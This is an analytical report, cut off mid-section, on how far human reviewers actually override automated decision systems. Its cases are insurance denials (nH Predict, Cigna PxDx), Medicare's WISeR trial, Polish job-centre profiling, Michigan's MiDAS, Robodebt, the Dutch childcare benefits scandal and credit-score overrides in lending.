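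A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, as a judge noted in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). But UnitedHealth introduced a new contractor, staff and program at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to nH Predict's forecasts, and still less to a target that naviHealth tightened in 2023.

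### What the Minnesota court will decide

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023.

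In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the legal claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's insurance documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on insurance claims, and the remaining question is whether the company did what those documents said. The court can answer it without deciding whether each patient medically needed more care.

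In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs argue that customers paid too much for their plans because UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of the human review promised as part of the plan. UnitedHealth wanted to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator, but the plaintiffs objected that it had raised this defence too late.

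The discovery order of 9 March 2026 may produce better evidence about the target than anything now public. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to hand over performance evaluation, pay and discipline records since November 2017 for care coordinators and the medical directors who make recommendations about these patients. It must also produce documents on what nH Predict was designed to do, including whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and on how the company's internal AI Review Board supervised it. Elkins did not require it to produce the program's source code, data or rules. The staff records are probably more useful than the code for the plaintiffs' argument about human judgement, because code that explains how nH Predict reached 17 days would not show what happened to a case manager who allowed 25.

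Elkins left open whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to decide coverage. On 4 September, UnitedHealth Group again denied doing so in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). It also denied the paragraph in which the plaintiffs allege the 1% target. That paragraph makes several claims, including that UnitedHealth intentionally limits its employees' discretion and fires those who deviate. Since naviHealth's spokesperson had already discussed the target with STAT, the denial does not necessarily mean that there was no target.

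No court has yet found that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, and the case is not yet a certified class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Why 90% is not an error rate

The most widely repeated claim about nH Predict is that it is wrong 90% of the time. It comes from the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), where they write that UnitedHealth knows the program "has a 90% error rate". They base this on their allegation that more than 90% of patients' denials are reversed through internal appeals or by federal administrative judges. They make that allegation "upon information and belief", a lawyer's phrase for something a party believes but has not yet proved.

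This is a *reversal rate*, the share of challenged decisions that someone overturns. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both numbers are right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 9,980 denials, which could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

People who appeal are probably not typical. Some appeal because their case is unusually strong, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But very sick people may have good cases and nobody to pursue them. A reversal also does not always mean the first decision was unreasonable, because the second reviewer may have seen documents the first had not.

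The plaintiffs took the 0.2% figure from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. UnitedHealth says the 90% figure appears to describe Medicare Advantage insurers in general, not its own plans.

Better figures exist for prior authorization. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million such decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed roughly 10% of all denials. Had every denial been appealed, the share overturned could have been anywhere from about 10%, if all the unchallenged denials were sound, to about 98%, if none were. Narrowing that range would require reviewing a random sample of unchallenged denials afresh.

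Those figures cover permission to begin care, but Lokken's family was contesting a decision to stop it. Ross and Herman found that fast-track appeals against decisions to end rehabilitation rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022 across all Medicare Advantage insurers. Enrolment also grew, so the rise does not prove that decisions got worse.

A patient can also appear in these statistics several times. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals against naviHealth in July 2022 and lost a third days later. One former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, to restart the review. naviHealth said it issues repeated denials when an obstacle to going home has been removed, or when it disagrees with the outside reviewer. A patient who wins two appeals still has to leave after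 losing the third.

nH Predict forecasts how many days of care a patient will need. To find its error rate, one would compare its forecasts with how long patients needed care, including those who recovered sooner than expected. Even a perfect measure of wrongful denials would not give that rate, because a wrongful denial could result from the forecast, the case manager or the physician.

### Signing denials in batches

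Cigna, another large insurer, had a program that left its doctors almost no opportunity to disagree. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described it in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The program, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis codes for which Cigna will pay. It flags mismatched claims for denial, and a doctor signs the denials in batches.

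Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials.

At naviHealth, case managers knew their patients and often believed the forecast was wrong, but they could be penalized under the target for acting on that belief. A Cigna doctor who submitted fifty denials without opening a file had no reason to think any particular denial was wrong, so removing the penalties for overriding would have changed nothing.

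Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that similar technology has been in use for years. It checks claims for common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments and lets Cigna pay doctors faster when the codes match. The review takes place after treatment, so Cigna says it does not deny anyone care.

Much of this is reasonable, since matching two codes requires no medical training and a doctor who spent ten minutes confirming each mismatch would be wasting time. But a mismatch shows only that the codes are not on Cigna's list together. The patient's notes might still show that the test was necessary, and checking that takes medical judgement. A patient who has already had the test may also have to pay for it. If Cigna thinks no judgement is needed, the doctor's signature seems to serve only to satisfy rules that require a doctor to make the decision.

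Customers sued Cigna over PxDx in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026*, Albarazi (2026) expected several cases, including this one, to help define the legal limits of AI in health care. Potter wrote in late September that Cigna was still fighting the suit. Humana, which used naviHealth, faces a similar class action over nH Predict.

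### Four minutes and a dashboard

Cigna also measured the speed of doctors who did open files. Debby Day, a former medical director there, spoke to Rucker and Armstrong for *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (2024). Nurses prepared the cases and recommended a decision, and Day checked their work before she signed a denial. She said she found errors that could have led to wrongful denials.

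Managers tracked the doctors' output on a dashboard that compared the time they took with an expected handling time, about four minutes for some kinds of case. Day took longer than Cigna wanted. She said her managers threatened to fire her if she did not speed up, and that the way to meet the targets was to "deny, deny, deny".

Approving a request can be as quick as denying it, but in Day's account the time limit favoured denials because a nurse had already recommended denial and drafted the reasons before the doctor saw the case. A doctor who agreed could copy those reasons and close the case, while one who suspected a mistake had to go back through the records, and four minutes was often too little time to find out what was wrong.

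Cigna said that it does not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations and expects thorough, independent reviews. Day is one former employee in dispute with her managers. The dashboard measured speed, which is much easier to count than the quality of decisions, so her low score does not prove that her slower decisions were better. Cigna could test whether slower reviews are better by comparing how often independent reviewers overturned denials by its fastest and slowest doctors in similar cases.

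Although the recommendation came from a nurse rather than an algorithm, Day's position was much like that of the naviHealth staff, because her employer had decided in advance how much time to allow for disagreement.

### Medicare pays contractors from savings

Traditional Medicare has required prior authorization for far fewer services than the private plans. In January 2026, it began a six-year trial of wider checks, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other software to help review requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Healthcare providers can request approval beforehand or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

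Software can assist with the review, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request does not meet Medicare's rules. Medicare pays each company a percentage of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for the company's performance on quality measures.

Suppose a company's share of savings is 10%. If the software recommends refusing a $20,000 procedure and the clinician agrees, the company stands to earn $2,000, provided the refusal isn't overturned. If the clinician overrides the software and approves the procedure, there are no savings to share. The payment rule applies to the company, so its effect on the clinician depends on how the company sets salaries, bonuses and targets. As far as is known, naviHealth's case managers were not paid a share of savings either, but they still felt their employer's interest in shorter stays through their performance goals.

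Medicare defends the trial by saying that it covers services with a record of waste and that its safeguards prevent improper refusals. The waste is real. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, far more than any increase in patients with wounds could explain. Providers may resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the usual appeals remain available if Medicare later rejects a claim.

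A Medicare spokesperson also said that the companies are not allowed to have compensation arrangements tied to denial rates (Sausser and Tahir, *AI Will Soon Have a Say in Approving or Denying Medicare Treatments*, KFF Health News, 2025). This rules out a bonus for refusing a set proportion of requests, but a company paid from averted spending still earns more when more of its refusals stand. The quality adjustment could offset this if wrongful refusals cost the company enough, but Medicare would first have to detect them. If it relied on appeals, it would miss the refusals that nobody challenged, which in Medicare Advantage were almost nine out of ten. Re-examining a random sample of refused requests would catch some of the wrongful refusals that went unchallenged, and checking the companies' internal targets would show whether a clinician can approve an expensive treatment without being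 penalized at the next performance review.

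## Why do welfare officials so rarely overturn the computer?

Between 2014 and 2019, a computer program sorted unemployed people at Polish job centres into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. The labour ministry left the final decision to counsellors, who had no need to save an insurer money. According to early figures, they changed the program's result in 0.58% of cases.

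Poland had too little money to offer every unemployed person training, subsidised work or a grant to start a business. Before the reform, about 90% of the unemployed belonged to a group with legal priority, so staff in almost 350 local offices chose among them largely as they saw fit. The ministry wanted all the offices to use a common standard.

The program used answers to 24 questions. Eight, such as age, sex, education and length of unemployment, came from existing records. A counsellor obtained the other 16 in an interview by matching what the person said to a list of ready-made answers, which the ministry advised counsellors to keep out of sight. The program gave the answers points and calculated two totals, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for readiness to return to it. It then compared the weighted totals with fixed cut-offs and assigned a "profile of assistance".

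Profile I was for people likely to find work with little help. People in profile II, the largest group, could apply for the widest range of programmes. Those in profile III, about a third of the unemployed, had no access to the regular programmes, and the special ones meant for them hardly existed. Nobody could appeal against their profile.

### What it cost to change a profile

A counsellor could accept a profile without giving a reason but had to justify any change in writing, much as in the Home Office's IPIC tool. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) describes the procedure, drawing on interviews and the ministry's handbook. The software recorded every change, the ministry could inspect the record, and a message highlighted in green reminded counsellors of this. According to *Poland*, an article published by AlgorithmWatch,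 a group that studies automated decisions, staff mostly lacked the time to consider profiles in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

Counsellors probably did lack time. In 2014, there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average profiling interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. A written justification could easily have taken as long as the interview.

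In the override threshold, the paperwork raised the effort of disagreeing (c), and fear of supervisors raised the penalty for a mistaken override (W). Little raised the penalty for accepting a wrong profile (A), because unemployed people could not appeal, and some did not even know they had a profile, so they were unlikely to cause trouble. Profile III also meant less work for counsellors. One office saw people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. A counsellor there told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that not having to look after profile III was "a big plus", because it gave her time for people she could help.

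Many counsellors knew how to change a profile, since 49.3% had done so at least once. At a rate of 0.58%, a counsellor who profiled each of 234 clients once would change one or two profiles.

But counsellors could also disagree in a way that the override rate doesn't count. They chose which ready-made answers to enter, so they could influence the profile before the program calculated it. One question was about what made it difficult for the person to find work, and its 22 possible answers included neither homelessness nor a criminal record. For a homeless person, one counsellor would enter "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, or "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Some staff made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III, whatever the score.

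Counsellors could change an answer without justifying it or leaving a record of an override, so they may have used a good deal of discretion even where the override rate was low. That discretion did not always help the unemployed person, who could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many offices the computer effectively decided, while in others staff treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the person wanted.

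### Could the profiles have been right?

Researchers sometimes take a low override rate as evidence that human oversight is nominal. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six American systems, uses the documented rate at which reviewers reject recommendations to judge this. The Polish system would do badly on this test, but so would a system whose recommendations were almost always right.

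The Polish profiles were probably not very good. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data about unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model (a statistical method for measuring traits such as motivation). They had also fitted the formula to prior assumptions rather than to the results of analysis. The ministry wanted 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, and it tuned the formula to get as close to this split as possible.

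The ministry later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. Internal documents estimated that moving the boundaries between profiles would change the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. Their circumstances had not changed, so their old and new profiles could not both have described their needs correctly. By comparison, counsellors, who had met the people concerned, revised about one profile in 170.

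The counsellors do not seem to have been satisfied either. *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, reports on a workshop about algorithms in job centres and says that staff accepted profiles even when they knew them to be wrong. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local offices considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These percentages are hard to reconcile with a system in which only one result in 170 needed correcting, though they are not error rates, since an office can find a profile useless without thinking it wrong.

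A better defence of the low override rate is that profiling rationed scarce help. Moving someone into profile II only allowed them to apply for that help, and if they got a place on a course, someone else probably did not. A counsellor might reasonably have thought it fairer to apply the same rough formula to everyone than to make exceptions for the people who argued best. That would justify restraint, but the statute, as Poland's Constitutional Tribunal quoted it, instead required job centres to set a profile promptly after registration, offering the range of help appropriate to the person's needs.

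The limits on counsellors had several sources. The law required a profile for each person and closed most programmes to profile III. The software required a justification and displayed the warning. The caseloads and the fear of supervisors came from how the offices were funded and managed. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on staff oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and argues that earlier research focused too much on the mental limitations that make people rely on computers. Training counsellors to be more sceptical would not have given them time to write justifications.

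The Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 on the narrower ground that parliament, rather than the government, should have specified which personal data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### What Michigan found when it checked again

Michigan reviewed findings that its system and staff had already made, and such a review gives much better evidence of error than an override rate. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. In many cases, no employee took part in the decision.

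Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes people who lost wages, tax refunds and homes after false accusations. When they challenged the accusations, their lawyers discovered that the agency could not produce evidence to support them. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

The state's review first covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, and found that the fraud finding was wrong in 93% of them (Associated Press, 2017). The agency then reviewed cases that the computer had flagged but staff had also worked on. By its May progress report, it had reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). It published the final figures in August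 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| How the agency made the fraud finding | Reversed in early results | Reversed in final results |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 93% of 22,427 | 85% of 40,195 |
| Computer, then staff | 47.5% of 14,454 | 44% of 22,589 |

The agency seems to have changed how it counted between May and August, so the early and final percentages may not describe the same categories. In May it counted about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, but the August total for cases referred to an investigator was 22,589. The total under review also grew from roughly 50,000 to 62,784.

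Even so, the agency ultimately reversed findings made by the computer alone almost twice as often as those involving an investigator. These figures can't establish that the investigators prevented about half the errors.

The cases may have differed from the start. The agency did not assign them to investigators at random, and these announcements do not explain how the program selected cases to refer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the second group as involving both staff and contact with the claimant. If an investigator phoned someone and learned that they had misunderstood a form, the phone call may have mattered more than the investigator's judgement. People who are easy to reach may also have different cases from people who have moved or stopped opening their post.

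The comparison also leaves out the investigators' successes. The review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, so the 22,589 cases do not include any in which an investigator cleared a flagged claimant.

Suppose the computer was wrong in 85 of every 100 cases it referred to investigators, the same rate as in the cases it decided alone. If the investigators confirmed all 15 correct accusations and 12 of the wrong ones, they would have stopped 73 false accusations, and 12 of the 27 penalties, or 44%, would be wrong. Now suppose the computer referred stronger cases, of which only 44% were wrong, and the investigators confirmed every one. The review would again find that 44% of the penalties were wrong, although the investigators had stopped nothing. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require knowing how many flagged claimants the investigators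 cleared.

*Better Together?* (2025) found that human oversight can do some good in child-protection screening, so the more favourable interpretation is plausible. But on either interpretation, the later review overturned more than four in ten of the fraud findings that remained after staff involvement.

### When reviewers use the computer's method

The agency's May figures help explain why so many errors remained despite staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job and claimed unemployment benefits for the remaining eight. Their employer would report $6,500 for the quarter. Averaged over thirteen weeks, that is $500 a week, so the person appears to have worked throughout the eight weeks they were claiming.

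An investigator who followed the agency's method would have confirmed the computer's accusation, even with an hour to spend on the case and no pressure from a manager. The limit on reviewers thus came from the agency's own practice. The US Department of Labor later judged that practice unacceptable and told the agency to stop using averages to show that someone had worked while claiming benefits.

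Without these averaging cases, the reversal rate falls from 47.5% to about 20%. Most of the other reversals depended on information the agency got after its original decision. In 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, it took into account relevant information it had already received since the decision. In another 5%, or about 340 cases, there had been no overpayment, so there could be no fraud.

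A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most cases people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers were often reluctant to do, so some guilty people probably benefited. The 93% and 85% figures are therefore error rates for accusations of fraud, not for findings of overpayment, though this distinction matters more for repairing the program than for someone whose wages the state has seized for fraud.

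The state also had money at stake. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million by the time of the first results, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. This suggests that the agency had less reason to look for false accusations than for missed fraud, though it doesn't show that anyone told investigators to confirm accusations.

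Since August 2015, the agency has had trained staff make every fraud determination. That ended automatic decisions, but it would not have corrected the averaging if staff had kept using it.

### What Australia told its compliance officers

Australia's Robodebt scheme also used averaging, to find welfare recipients who had supposedly been overpaid. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, proposed the scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015. The department took income figures from the tax office and spread them evenly over the period they covered. But entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, so someone who had worked for only half the year could appear to owe money for the months they hadn't worked.

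Compliance officers understood the problem. In the podcast *The woman who exposed Robodebt*, an officer recalls a manager explaining the plan to staff who had always tried to avoid averaging over long periods. Managers also told officers to stop looking at the department's existing files on people, which might have shown when a person had worked and so whether the debt was real.

The Australian officers were restricted differently from Michigan's investigators, who could examine a case at length and still apply a bad method. The officers knew their method was bad, but their managers kept them from the evidence that could have corrected it in an individual case. Automation bias doesn't explain their compliance, since they had said from the beginning that the averages would be wrong.

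People who disputed a debt could ask for an internal review, but the reviewers also had difficulty checking it. Luke Baker, an authorised review officer from 2014 to 2017, gave evidence to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023) reports him saying that the debt team used to supply an explanation of each debt, but that this was missing under Robodebt. He also said staff had no training in reviewing decisions based on averaging. A reviewer who hasn't been shown the steps of a calculation can't point to the faulty one.

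Targets made it harder to object. Karen Harfield, a general manager for compliance, told the commission that senior staff resisted overhauling the scheme because the government's budget required more interventions (*Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, The New Daily, 2022). A former compliance officer who testified under the pseudonym Craig Simpson described a "total obsession" with performance indicators and said managers effectively told staff who raised concerns to shut up. If a department has promised a set number of interventions, an officer who takes the time to examine one properly delays the next.

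Some employees objected anyway. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014, when the scheme was still a proposal. Other public servants told the commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some left the public service. Riotact (2023) published accounts from staff who stayed anonymous because they feared repercussions. One wrote that employees at their service centre had considered the averaging illegal and unfair from the first day.

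These officers were right about the law. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that income averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The restrictions on them therefore came from management. Applying the law properly would have required different decisions, so a reviewer in their position couldn't satisfy both the employer and the statute.

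Inquiry evidence has its own bias, because the commission was investigating a scheme that had already collapsed, and employees who had been content with it had little reason to come forward. The testimony also provides no override rate to compare with Poland's. Several witnesses described what managers told staff in similar terms, so the testimony is good evidence of those instructions, but it is weak evidence of how many debts officers would have cancelled if they had been free to do so.

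Software can also limit staff after they have made a decision. In a case made public in 2022, Australia's welfare agency had agreed to pause collecting a debt from a woman with a brain injury while a tribunal considered it. Staff confirmed that her record showed the pause, yet a debt recovery team kept calling to demand payment. Her adviser cited the case as an example of employees being unable to override an automated process.

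### All or nothing in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials often had no proportionate response available even when they examined a case correctly. The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare in advance and checked their entitlement later. From 2013, it used a model to score applications for risk and sent high-scoring ones to an official for manual review.

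Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. One of the factors it used was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official who knew that nationality had raised the score could have disregarded it, and one who knew that the cause was an unusual number of childcare hours could have checked the hours. Without a reason, the official had to search the whole file for a problem that might not exist, and probably began by suspecting that it did.

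Under the recovery rule, a parent who made a mistake could then have to repay the entire allowance. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 a year, of which the allowance covered €8,000 and the parent was supposed to pay €2,000. If the parent could prove only €1,500 in payments, the tax authority could reclaim the full €8,000. An official who thought the missing €500 was an innocent mistake could only overlook it or impose a debt sixteen times as large.

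The tax authority said that the law required full recovery, and for years the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, agreed. In October 2019 the court changed its interpretation, ruling that parents could keep an allowance in proportion to the costs they could show they had paid, and that the authority had to weigh parents' interests when deciding how much to recover. Parliament had not amended the law in the meantime, so officials had been allowed more discretion than the authority or the court had recognised.

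Officials weren't given reasons for the risk scores because of how the model was designed and how the authority used it, while the recovery rule came from an interpretation of the law that applied whether a computer, a colleague or an anonymous tip had drawn attention to the parent. Showing officials the reasons for each score would have helped them dismiss bad flags, but it would not have helped a parent with a real €500 shortfall. A parliamentary inquiry criticised the government, the legislature and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

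### Welfare systems in use today

Public descriptions of current systems often identify who is responsible for a decision without showing how that person makes it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (August 2026) examines Avola, a program that helps caseworkers assess whether people qualify for benefits. Avola's entry in a public algorithm register, where authorities describe their automated tools, emphasises that the program makes no decisions automatically and that caseworkers have the final say.

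The study calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers may feel obliged to accept a result because it seems objective, or because their managers have presented the program as neutral. If they miss an error, someone may lose a benefit they are entitled to. The study reaches this conclusion by working through how the safeguard could fail. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show whether Avola's caseworkers rubber-stamp its results or correct them every day.

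The Polish register would have looked just as reassuring, since counsellors there also had the final say. An override rate would help, but it should come with the number of cases each caseworker handles, the steps required to disagree with the system, and the results of re-examining a random sample of accepted outputs. Michigan's review shows why re-examination is needed. Investigators had been involved in all 22,589 cases in its second group, yet 44% of the findings were later overturned.

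British officials who check housing benefit claims appear much more willing to disagree with a computer. In June 2024, the Guardian reported government data obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Over three years, about two thirds of the claims that an automated system had marked as high risk turned out to be legitimate, so the officials who checked them evidently did not treat a flag as proof. Roughly 200,000 people had been investigated unnecessarily.

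But officials use a flag of this kind to decide which claims to investigate, whereas a Polish profile was already a decision. An official who finds nothing wrong with a flagged claim hasn't overridden anything, and the claimant keeps receiving the benefit, so the two rates are not comparable. The British figure also can't show whether a flag made officials more likely to find fault with the remaining third. To test that, the government could mix randomly chosen claims in with the flagged ones without telling officials which were which, and compare their findings with those of officials who knew.

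## Do lenders do better when staff can override a credit model?

Overrides are easier to judge in lending than in welfare or insurance, because a borrower eventually repays the loan or doesn't. Several studies have used repayment and profit to test whether staff improve on a credit model. They suggest that staff help when they have information about a borrower that the model lacks, but that discretion also lets favouritism, tiredness and pressure to meet targets affect their decisions.

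### Overrides on each side of the cutoff

Suppose a bank's rule is to approve anyone with a credit score of 640 or more. One applicant scores 655, but tells the loan officer that her largest customer has just cancelled its contract. If the officer refuses her, that is a *high-side override*. Another applicant scores 625 because he missed payments during an illness he has since recovered from. If the officer approves him, that is a *low-side override*.

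Either decision could be right. In a year or two the bank will know whether the man repaid, but it will never know whether the woman would have repaid if it had lent to her.

### Why bank supervisors count overrides

These definitions appear in Appendix D of *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. The terms also apply to interest rates, where a high-side override means charging more than the bank's policy indicates and a low-side override means charging less. Examiners ask a bank who may override a score and on what grounds, how staff document their reasons, and how many overrides of each type they made.

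Examiners then look for unequal treatment. If officers approved some white applicants below the cutoff for a reason such as a long relationship with the bank, examiners look for Black applicants with the same relationship and similar or better scores whom the bank refused. For high-side overrides, examiners check whether the reason for refusing a Black applicant with a passing score also applied to white applicants who got loans with similar or worse scores.

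The OCC lists several signs that staff may have too much discretion, including excessive overrides, multiple criteria with no guidance on which matters most, and frequent use of "other" or "miscellaneous" as a reason. The last sign would also apply to the Home Office caseworkers who often chose "not listed" when rejecting IPIC's recommendations.

Examiners also check what staff did before the computer calculated the score. They compare 50 refused applicants from a protected group who scored just below the cutoff with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored just above it. They look at whether staff recorded both groups' details in the same way and gave them the same help. An officer who helps one applicant explain an old debt can change the score without overriding the model, much as Polish counsellors could influence a profile through the answers they ticked.

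Overrides at Deposit Guaranty National Bank in Mississippi led to a federal lawsuit in the 1990s. According to the US Department of Justice, branch officers could reject applicants with passing scores and approve those with failing ones, but they applied their criteria inconsistently and the bank did not monitor them adequately. American Banker's *Fair-Lending Suit Will Cost Tenn. Banking Company $3M* reports that Black applicants for home improvement loans were three times as likely to be rejected as white applicants. The two groups' finances may have differed, so the ratio alone would not prove discrimination, but the government also alleged that officers were stricter with Black applicants than with white applicants who had comparable financial histories. The bank settled for $3 million, and its new owner agreed to introduce its own, more objective lending system in the branches.

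Frequent overrides can also mean that the model is flawed. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of short essays, Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo Home Mortgage wrote that overrides are most common when a score omits an important risk factor. A high override rate may therefore be a reason to rebuild the score. If the lender restricted overrides instead, it would lose the evidence of the flaw without fixing it.

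Stanley Longhofer, an economist at Wichita State University, objected in the same collection to the word "override". He argued that a mortgage score sorts applicants into yes, no and maybe, and is meant to find the maybes, who need a person's judgement. He also thought lenders might reverse the model too rarely, because a second look takes effort and investors who buy mortgages may not want loans a model has rejected. In the override threshold, c includes this effort, and an unsaleable loan is a cost of approving someone even if they repay. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition of nonprofit groups, complained that existing second reviews often seemed merely to confirm the refusal.

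Bankers in the 1990s believed that examiners would investigate a lender that overrode more than 10% of its scores. Compliance Action (1999), a publication for bank compliance staff, called this "the word on the street" and warned that the rule was not in the written examination procedures. It advised banks to audit their overrides when the rate reached 5% or even less. Appendix D contains no threshold, and a fixed one would be a poor test of fairness, because one bank could override only 2% of scores but always in favour of white applicants, while another could override 15% for a sensible reason that it applied to everybody.

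As of March 2026, the January 2023 edition of the handbook was still current, but in July 2025 the OCC had removed its references to disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The comparisons described above remain because they concern disparate treatment, which means treating similar applicants differently. The deletion probably matters more for models than for staff. Examiners still check whether a model uses a forbidden characteristic such as race, but the handbook no longer includes the section on testing scoring algorithms for disparate impact.

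### A slider for half the lenders

The first experiment made it easier to disagree with a model. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, which scores business customers for suppliers that sell to them on credit. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late and converts the prediction into a credit score and a recommended credit limit. The sample contained 428 of these suppliers (the "lenders") and nearly 500,000 borrowers.

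Half the lenders, chosen at random, got an on-screen slider that started at the recommended limit, with an instruction inviting them to move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommendation but could still lend more or less than that amount, so the experiment compared easier and harder ways to override. The gap between recommended and actual lending grew 18% more among lenders who had the slider.

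Overall, customers of the lenders with the slider went on to pay more promptly and have better credit scores. But this improvement came entirely from private companies with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For public companies, and for private ones on social media, the two groups of lenders did equally well. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to use sources such as social media, so a person had less to add.

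Lenders with the slider took on worse credit risks when they faced strong competition for a customer. They also won more future orders from those customers. A supplier may reasonably accept some late payments in exchange for more sales, but the model predicted only lateness. If Credit2B had judged these overrides by late payment alone, it would have counted them as mistakes.

Costello and colleagues caution that the experiment was short and that they could not observe what each lender was trying to achieve. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

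Jansen, Nguyen and Shams compared machines with people more directly in *Rise of the Machines* (2025), a randomised experiment with car loans. Loans underwritten by machine earned 10.2% more profit than loans underwritten by people and had 6.8% fewer defaults. According to Chen, Cheng, Dou and Shao, whose study comes next, the human underwriters had an incentive to set interest rates too low to win customers, and they were worse at handling complex applications. The result is a good argument against replacing the machine with those underwriters, but it doesn't show what they would have done if they had seen the machine's recommendation.

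### Loan officers who could overrule the AI

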